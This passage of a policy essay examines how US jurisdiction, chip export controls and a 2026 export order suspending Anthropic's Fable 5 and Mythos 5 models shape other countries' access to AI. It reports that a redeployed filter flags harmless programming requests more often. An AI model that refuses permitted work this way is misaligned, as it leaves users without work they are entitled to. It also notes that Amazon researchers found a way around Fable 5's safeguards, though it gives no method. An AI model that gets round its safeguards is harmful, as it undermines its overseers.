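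Something similar could happen in Kenya, which is not among the ten countries. In 2025 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 were building a data centre there. If the centre offers accelerators, Kenya will leave the Compute Desert with a score of 1 of 1 on territory and 0 of 1 on ownership. A data centre in another country could still process the bookkeeper's question to Claude.

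## How one state's law reaches chips and data centres in another

If Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 finish their data centre in Kenya, Kenyan law will apply to it because of its location. American law can also apply because Microsoft is an American company, American authorities can demand data that Microsoft holds, and American export rules still cover AI chips after they leave the factory.

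### Authority over a company

The territorial principle of international law lets a state regulate activity that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle also lets it regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues argue that a company operating a data centre abroad therefore gives its home government a "jurisdictional hook" in the host country.

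On this basis, Washington could make Microsoft keep records of large training runs in Kenya or stop serving a customer there. The order would bind Microsoft because the company is American, but not G42 or the Kenyan state. Kenya could order Microsoft's local subsidiary to do the opposite, and Kenyan police could enter the data centre, which American officials could not do without permission. Microsoft would then have to break one country's law, and it has far more to lose in the United States.

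Because of such legal links, Richardson and colleagues estimate that American law could reach 76 per cent of the world's data centre capacity and 80 per cent of AI data centre capacity. Both estimates count every project without a known operator as out of reach. If American companies run the same share of those projects as of the others, the first estimate rises to nearly 89 per cent. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, so they exclude the construction boom since then.

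Among countries with projects run by known American or Chinese operators, 26 had American but not Chinese operators, eight had Chinese but not American ones, and five, including Kenya, had both. A Kenyan ministry could in principle move its work to a Chinese-run site if Washington ordered American operators to stop. It would still depend on American chip designs, because every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used them.

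### Demands for data

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant had no force in Ireland, and the case reached the Supreme Court. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

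The demand must be part of a criminal investigation, and prosecutors need a judge's warrant to read the content of messages. The Act applies to communications and cloud providers, including foreign ones that do enough business in the United States to fall under the jurisdiction of its courts. If Microsoft stored the bookkeeper's question in Nairobi, a US judge could order the company to hand it over and might forbid the company from telling her.

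A provider can ask the court to cancel the order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to sign such agreements. A provider can also raise conflicts with other countries' laws, but the outcome then depends on the judge's general willingness to respect foreign law.

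China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and it does not limit this duty to criminal cases. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Even if it does not, a parent company in Shenzhen would find it hard to refuse a request about a server in Nairobi.

Host states have responded with laws that forbid compliance with foreign orders. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. The EU's data protection regulation does not recognise a foreign court's order as binding unless it is based on an international agreement. Such laws give a company a reason to resist a foreign order but do not cancel it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry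 under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had not happened.

The United States also worries about foreign access to data. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) prohibits or restricts certain transactions that would give countries of concern, or persons tied to them, access to Americans' sensitive personal data. The rule keeps the data from reaching a company that a foreign government could compel to hand it over, avoiding a conflict between courts.

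Encryption offers similar protection if only the customer has the key, because the provider then cannot hand over readable data. However, a model normally has to process a question in readable form, so encryption protects stored files better than it protects a conversation with Claude.

### Export rules that follow the chip

Many of Nvidia's Taiwanese-made accelerators never enter the United States, but American export law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in January 2025, contains a version for advanced computing chips.

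Unlike an order to Microsoft, the rule binds people of any nationality who export a covered chip, send it on to a third country or transfer it within that country. A Kenyan reseller needs a US licence to sell such a chip to a Chinese company even if neither has ever done business in the United States. The US government cannot easily arrest the reseller, but it can cut off the reseller's access to further American technology.

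A host state can keep American inspectors out or decline to punish its own resellers, but it then risks receiving fewer chips. Smugglers can evade the rule, and it has no effect on chips that contain no American technology. Until recently it also had a large gap, because a Chinese company could rent abroad the chips it was not allowed to buy.

### From country tiers to a list of exceptions

CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes the US export controls of October 2022, which stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. The controls were based partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with a version for China that exchanged data more slowly but was otherwise nearly as powerful, and the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the thresholds a year later.

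The AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing requirements, which had applied to China and some other countries, to the whole world. It had three tiers. Companies in the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect refusal. All other countries, including Kenya, India and Switzerland, were in the middle tier, where each had a general limit of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. A country could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies from the top tier could build beyond these limits if they met security conditions, but could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country.

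Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives 15 May 2025 as the general deadline for compliance. On 13 May, after protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal it for another eighteen months. Until then, the worldwide licence requirement remained law, but the Bureau enforced it only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

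The administration also relaxed the controls on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. It caps shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the number sold to customers in the United States, and requires the buyer to screen anyone who might use the chips remotely.

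### The Emirati exception

The UAE received much better terms in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced chips without a licence, under a cooperation framework from May 2025. The same applies to eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and to their subsidiaries. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or an individual approval, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs pointed out that the change is therefore narrower than many press reports suggested.

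G42 and its affiliate Core42 are also on the approved list, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply again unless they have become American companies by then. Becoming American would bring them under the nationality principle, giving Washington a legal basis for regulating their data centres in exchange for the chips. Both partners in the Kenyan project would then be American.

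The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites Emirati support for US national security interests, including in a recent military operation that the rule links to Iran. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks. The rule also promises to "favorably review" chip exports involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company affiliated with President Trump's family. Whatever the motives, the UAE got access to chips by bargaining with Washington, whereas the Diffusion Rule had at least published the same limits for every country in a tier.

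### Renting chips across a border

Since 2009 the Bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Bureau explicit power over remote access. Without waiting for a new law, the Bureau partly got around this limit on its power with a rule of 19 November 2026, which regulates the movement of the chip based on what the seller knows about who will use it.

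According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several buildings.

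The rule also restored the licence requirements for the country groups that the Bureau had covered before the Diffusion Rule, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the commerce secretary sees a higher-than-normal risk of chips being diverted from these five countries. American companies operating there are exempt, although the exporter has to report the shipments. Together with the earlier rules, this produces the following results:

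| Buyer of advanced accelerators | Licence needed in late November 2026? |
|---|---|
| Kenyan company with Kenyan customers | No |
| Kenyan company renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Kenya | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes |
| Microsoft in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report it |
| Emirati ministry | No |
| G42 in the UAE | No, until 6 April 2027 |
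| Company in China buying H200s | Yes, with case-by-case review |

A Malaysian company now faces a restriction in Malaysia that Microsoft does not. This gives American companies an advantage there, and the more data centres they operate, the more the US government can regulate because the operator is American. The Emirati approvals do not override rules about how a buyer uses the chips, so G42 would also need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

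Chips already in data centres are harder to control. A data centre already providing significant compute to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat applies to future shipments because the US government cannot switch off the accelerators the data centre already owns. Morrison Foerster also says the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

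The host governments did not resist. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, said that data centres had to follow the US rules, as CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported two days after the announcement. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reported that Singapore did not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other states' laws. Both countries have full authority over their own territory, but if they used it to defy Washington, they could lose access to the chips that make their data centres valuable.

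### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered a general explanation of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so many global networks come to depend on a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state also needs the laws and agencies to carry it out.

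One example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get records from SWIFT's American operations centre. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

The CLOUD Act helps the United States use cloud companies for surveillance, and export rules let it use chip design as a chokepoint. Chip controls work more slowly than exclusion from SWIFT, however. An excluded bank loses the service at once, whereas a country under chip controls is left with accelerators that become outdated over time.

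China is the best test of whether this leverage lasts. Rhodium Group described the October 2023 controls as a bet that partners would eventually cooperate and that time would favour the United States, even as China tried to replace American technology. Malaysia's response supports the first part of the bet, but the evidence on the second is less favourable. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the Bureau underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. It also cites a phone Huawei launched in 2023, whose 7-nanometre processor was much more advanced than the 14-to-16-nanometre limit the controls had tried to impose on Chinese factories. By July 2026 China had built the world's fastest supercomputer, LineShine, entirely from domestic chips, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

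One supercomputer shows that Chinese companies can make the chips, but Epoch AI's low forecast for Huawei's output suggests that the chokepoint still limits how many they can make. Making a substitute accelerator requires advanced memory and manufacturing equipment, which the US government also restricts. US leverage would weaken much faster if other countries that supply them, such as the Netherlands, stopped cooperating.

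Making its own chips was already official Chinese policy in 2015, but the US export controls gave Chinese companies a reason to share that goal. A cloud company that could buy Nvidia's accelerators had little reason to put up with Huawei's. Once it could not rely on Nvidia, its orders began to pay for Huawei's improvements. Selling H200s to China might slow this process, but it would also give Chinese developers more compute for advanced models, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns. The US government therefore cannot fully pursue both limiting Chinese compute and slowing China's move to its own chips.

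Demands for data are easier to escape than chip controls. A European hospital can move its records to a European provider using existing technology, though it may lose some features. The more often American prosecutors use the CLOUD Act abroad, the stronger the case for moving becomes. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) list foreign access to data and the fear of export controls among governments' reasons for building their own AI systems, but conclude that complete independence is infeasible for almost any country. Brookings, which published the report, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TSMC, which would lose business if many countries tried to become independent. However, the figures on chip production also support the report's conclusion.

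Kenya cannot respond as China did, because it has neither the home market nor the money to develop an accelerator. Its realistic alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, so American leverage over smaller countries will probably last until China has accelerators to spare.

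## How access to an AI model is granted and withdrawn

A country that can no longer buy accelerators still has the ones it bought earlier. Users of a hosted model have no such reserve, because the provider keeps the weights and can cut off access at any moment. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly this can happen. Copies of an open-weight model would have kept working, but their users are still dependent in other ways.

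### Using a model and holding a copy

Under hosted access, the provider's servers check the account's key before running the model for each request. The provider can end access by setting its servers to refuse requests from one account, one country or everyone, without help from police or courts where the user lives.

The provider can also change a model without withdrawing it. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new filter that flags harmless programming requests more often than before, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the filter blocks. Anthropic trained the filter while negotiating with the US government, and it applied to programmers in Kenya as well as those in California.

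American software companies had cut off foreign users before. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services.

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps working even if the developer takes the file off its website or goes bankrupt, but running it requires hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes at least 13 chips. Engineers can compress the weights to fit on fewer chips, usually with some loss of quality.

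Many users will therefore pay a cloud company to run an open-weight model for them. This is also hosted access, but they can move the same model to another cloud or to their own machines.

| | Claude through Anthropic | Open-weight model on a foreign cloud | Open-weight model on Kenyan-owned machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it today | Anthropic, its cloud suppliers or the US government | The cloud company or its home government | The owner, the power company or the Kenyan government |
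| Can the user move the same model? | Only to a provider that Anthropic allows | Yes | Yes |
| Who can withhold the next version | Anthropic or the US government | The developer or its home government | The developer or its home government |
| What a ban on chip sales to Kenya does | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Machines keep working, but the owner cannot add more |

### Eighteen days in June

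Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important systems against cyberattacks.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, required the company, until further notice, to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. This was formally a licence requirement, not a ban, but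 it took effect at once and Anthropic had no licence.

The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Euronews (2026) and the French Council described the suspension as applying to non-US users, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic's other models kept running, so the bookkeeper would have noticed no change if her program used Opus 4.8.

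Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions. Fable 5 still required a licence, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because officials could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

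On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a statement quoted by Fox Business in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Later accounts describe these steps differently. The law firm Mayer Brown puts one week between the first two letters, although they are dated two weeks apart. S&P Global describes a partial reversal, but Lutnick's statement covers both models without exception.

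### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carried a Reuters report on the letter. He did not explain how they might use them. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers that they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies its compute.

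*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said the flaw was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

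Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new model releases. It had tested the safeguards with the US government and others for thousands of hours before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

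Politics makes both sides' motives hard to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using them and that the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Some observers therefore saw the June order as punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* suggests that shutting the models down for everyone may have served a political purpose for Anthropic too.

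People outside the negotiations cannot fully determine how serious the flaw was, because the government did not publish its evidence and most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in restoring its product. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. But Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a much broader way around its safeguards, so officials had grounds to treat even a narrow one as a warning.

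### Whether answering a question is an export

Lutnick's first letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence. The Commerce Department can send one without publishing a rule, and it had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in this one:

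- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

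Lawyers who wrote before the letter became public had to guess which legal power it relied on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed to a related power over weapons of mass destruction, which Lutnick did not use.

Both grounds require an export of something the regulations cover. Model weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. The AI Diffusion Rule was the first to place them under export controls, but the department was no longer enforcing it. Users of a hosted model, however, receive only its answers.

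In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that using software remotely, like renting computing power, is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House's remote access bill was based on the same interpretation. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that the rules were made for the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas a hosted model is a service that anyone can call at any time.

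The department's best counterargument may be distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If this can produce a rough copy, access begins to look like a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct readable source code from the version a computer runs, but the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make the rule apply to software, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model an export.

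Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raised another possibility, that some individual answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build a controlled item, such as a cyberattack tool. This would avoid the problem that the weights never move, but it would justify restricting only those answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. Rozenshtein called the order's legal basis plausible three days after it was issued, before its text was public. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the text, called the legal basis novel and uncertain.

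The order's scope was also new, since the military intelligence provision concerns a short list of countries and the order covered Canada and Japan as well as China. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary.

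Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The company relied on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), its main claims are that the order went beyond the 2018 Act, the law on emergency economic powers and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions.

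Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The case therefore left the central question unanswered. The November rule on renting chips did not answer it either, because the rule regulates where chips go, not who may query a model.

### Who counted as foreign

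The regulations use the term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents of the United States. Anthropic and most newspapers wrote of "foreign nationals", which suggests that only citizenship mattered. Under the regulations, a Kenyan engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa counted as a foreign person, but a Kenyan colleague with a green card did not.

The rule for the second engineer depends on a legal fiction called a deemed export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If the engineer opens a file of model weights in California, that legally counts as an export to Kenya.

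It is less clear whether the order applied to Americans abroad. Anthropic described it as applying only to foreign nationals, but the letter also covered sending the models out of the country, which would ordinarily count as an export regardless of who received them. Because the company switched the models off for everyone, it never had to decide whether an American in Nairobi could keep using them.

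Some of Anthropic's researchers work directly with the model's weights, and giving a foreign researcher access to them is probably a release of technology, whereas a user in Kenya sees only the model's answers. The legal case was therefore stronger against a foreign researcher in California than against the user in Kenya, even though the researcher lived and worked under American law. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could shut out some of the people Anthropic needed to repair the flaw.

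The second letter replaced this rule with one that, from 26 June, made access to Mythos 5 depend on the user's employer. A foreign engineer could use the model only if their organisation was on the list. Under the original rule, Legion's Canadian staff could not lawfully use the model, even though Legion was an American company.

Access depended first on legal status and later on a government's approval of particular organisations. Both are ordinary tools of a state, and it was always clear which state was deciding. Territory, the basis of the textbook model of the state, does not explain who had access at any stage, and foreigners who lived and worked lawfully on that state's territory had no protection.

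### A kill switch or the wrong tool

European officials reacted within two days. Foo and Bayer of Reuters quoted Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, who accepted that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, insisted that Europe was not a security risk and urged quick adoption of measures to reduce its dependence on American and Asian technology, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

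Politicians who agree on little else responded by calling for AI sovereignty. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists Gabriel Attal of the French centre, Jordan Bardella of the French far right, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among them. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports less agreement on what to do, since Europe lacks the large data centres and power generation it would need.

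The French AI and Digital Council saw the order as a real use of the "kill switch", the much-discussed threat of digital services being cut off from abroad. It warned that data centres in France would not stop American services from being cut off, although they might give France some leverage in negotiations. The Council also thought the United States was deliberately targeting foreigners, partly to stop Chinese developers from distilling the models.

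Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disputes that reading of the motive. He writes in *The Anthropic episode* that officials reportedly first asked the company to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. He then reviews the laws they might have used to compel a withdrawal. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act is meant for directing production, and no American agency can recall software as it can recall a drug. Export control was the quickest tool available, and it works by separating Americans from foreigners.

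Christakis makes a good case that the wording came from the tool. But his argument that the measure fell equally on everyone fits the first two weeks better than what followed, because the exemptions of 26 June went to American organisations while allied cyber defenders kept waiting. He also concedes that nationality is a poor proxy for danger. The order did not cover an American criminal, but it did cover a French engineer protecting a hospital, for whom it made little difference whether the exclusion was deliberate.

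American critics worried more about the effect on customers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that the order hurt cyber defenders and let Chinese competitors gain ground. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd that the government would sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from using the best American models.

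### Access after the order

Since the withdrawal on 30 June, Anthropic has not needed a licence under the June order to let foreigners use either model. The bookkeeper could use Fable 5 from 1 July on the same terms as an American customer. But Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos 5. At the start of July it had restored that model to a set of US organisations. It was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones, so the government had a say in that choice even after the licence requirement ended.

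Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out the conditions attached to the withdrawal of the licence requirement. Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane had represented Legion, so it had reason to stress these gaps, but the quoted text supports its account.

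The government can also limit access without an order. At its request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the same request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler nevertheless told the House committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use the voluntary system. Foreign customers may never learn of such a restriction because it takes effect before the model is on sale.

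### Open weights as an escape

A Kenyan ministry that wants an AI service no foreign government can switch off could download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. It would give up some quality. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, only about three months behind the best public closed models in early December.

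How far open-weight models lag depends on the task and on which models they are compared with. Epoch AI estimated in October that they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the field that caused the June dispute. Raschka's comparison covers public models, so it leaves out models such as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use. Benchmarks are also a poor guide to how well a model handles Swahili or Kenyan tax law, where a local team could improve an open-weight model by retraining it.

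Three months is about five times as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. A ministry worried only about another interruption as short as Fable 5's might do better to keep using the strongest hosted model, with an open-weight one ready as a backup. Spencer Fane similarly suggests that companies make their suppliers prove they can substitute another model. The reasoning is different for a service that cannot stop for even a day, such as a hospital's, or for a government that expects a permanent cut-off.

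Open weights also weaken the case for switching off a hosted model. Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in the Kimi family, could reproduce the findings that had alarmed the government. The four House members asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. If they did, foreign military intelligence services could have used one of those instead. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading. However, open weights make safety fixes harder to distribute. Anthropic could give every Fable 5 user a new filter at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot update copies held by others.

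The ministry would still depend on whoever makes the next model. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the Chinese government could tell its companies to stop publishing weights, much as the US government told Anthropic to stop serving foreigners. Raschka calculated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leading closed models. Choosing Ergo would double the gap, and the US government could still intervene. The French Council thinks a bill under discussion in the US Congress could limit the sharing of weights.

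Chinese developers may themselves depend on American models. The Council considers it almost certain that laboratories such as DeepSeek caught up largely through distillation, which requires access to a stronger model. If so, blocking Chinese developers from hosted American models would also slow the development of the open-weight models that other countries use as a fallback. The size of this effect is uncertain because nobody has published a measure of how much Kimi's progress relies on distillation.

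The ministry still depends on suppliers for hardware. A ban on chip sales would not stop its current model from running, but the ministry could not serve many more users, and a later model might be too large for its machines.

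## Whether AI moves power away from territorial states

A Kenyan ministry that relies on Claude gives up some control over its own work, partly to Anthropic, a company, and partly to the United States, a territorial state. Writers who say that AI weakens the state often treat these as a single loss. A company may gain power over small and medium-sized states without gaining any over the state where it is headquartered. Four arguments from 2026 that AI is moving power concern different kinds of power: force, rule-making, knowledge and the authority to make final decisions.

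### Drones and the control of territory

Sims (2026) argues in The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* that cheap drones guided by AI weaken the link between holding land and holding power. A large territory used to protect a government because an invading army grew weaker the further it advanced, as Napoleon's did in Russia. A drone already smuggled into the country by an enemy does not have to cross that distance.

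On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in cargo trucks to strike Russian bombers as far away as Siberia. Ukrainians had trained the drones' software on photographs of a Tu-95 bomber in a museum, so the drones could recognise the aircraft and its weakest points. Twelve days later, Israel launched explosive drones from inside Iran against radar and missile sites, just before a bombing campaign. Sims expects rebels, terrorists and even ordinary people to get similar weapons. Governments of fragile countries could then lose regions to warlords, or to companies that rule on behalf of a great power, as the Hudson's Bay Company once did in North America.

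But states with capable intelligence services carried out both attacks, so they show one state penetrating another's territory rather than a private group displacing a government. Sims also concedes that the Ukrainian strike did not change the front line. Better evidence would be an armed group that used such drones to keep a government out of a district for years and collected taxes there. Sims mentions the Houthis in Yemen, whom American air strikes could not defeat, but they seized the capital in 2014, long before AI-guided drones were common.

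Sims does not expect strong states to lose power. Governments in Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia could use AI to scan communications, track everyone inside their borders and suppress violence, becoming what Sims calls an "AI Leviathan". This implies a wider gap between strong and weak states more than a decline of the territorial state. AI infrastructure could widen the gap further. A large data centre is a fixed target worth billions of dollars, so its owner has a reason to build it in a country that can defend its airspace.

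### A technology that governments did not build

Governments may also lack power over a technology because they had little part in making it. In *Nobody's Blueprint*, an essay for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, Kim (2026) compares AI with the internet. The US Defense Department funded ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, and federal agencies defined its protocols. When private firms arrived in the 1990s, they built on these public foundations, so the government could still influence the network through regulation, technical standards and its own purchases.

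AI companies built the foundations of their technology with private money. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2024, according to Stanford University figures that Kim cites. In her account, governments have lost influence over the technology's design and the ability to foresee how it will develop. The companies themselves can only partly foresee this, because they often discover what a model can do after they have trained it.

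This mainly describes the United States. Kenya never had those means of control over the early internet, so AI companies cannot have taken them away. Kim's other comparison, with genetically modified crops, also shows that a state can govern a technology it did not build. In the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety, without running rival research programmes. Kim wants similar rules for AI in public services and critical infrastructure, for transparency about training, and for automated decisions about jobs, credit and benefits.

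Kenya could adopt most of these rules for AI used on its territory, but they would be harder to enforce than the rules for crops. Customs officers can hold a shipment of seeds at the port while a laboratory tests it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change it overnight from another country. Rules about training would be harder still to enforce, because Kenyan inspectors have no right to enter an AI laboratory in California.

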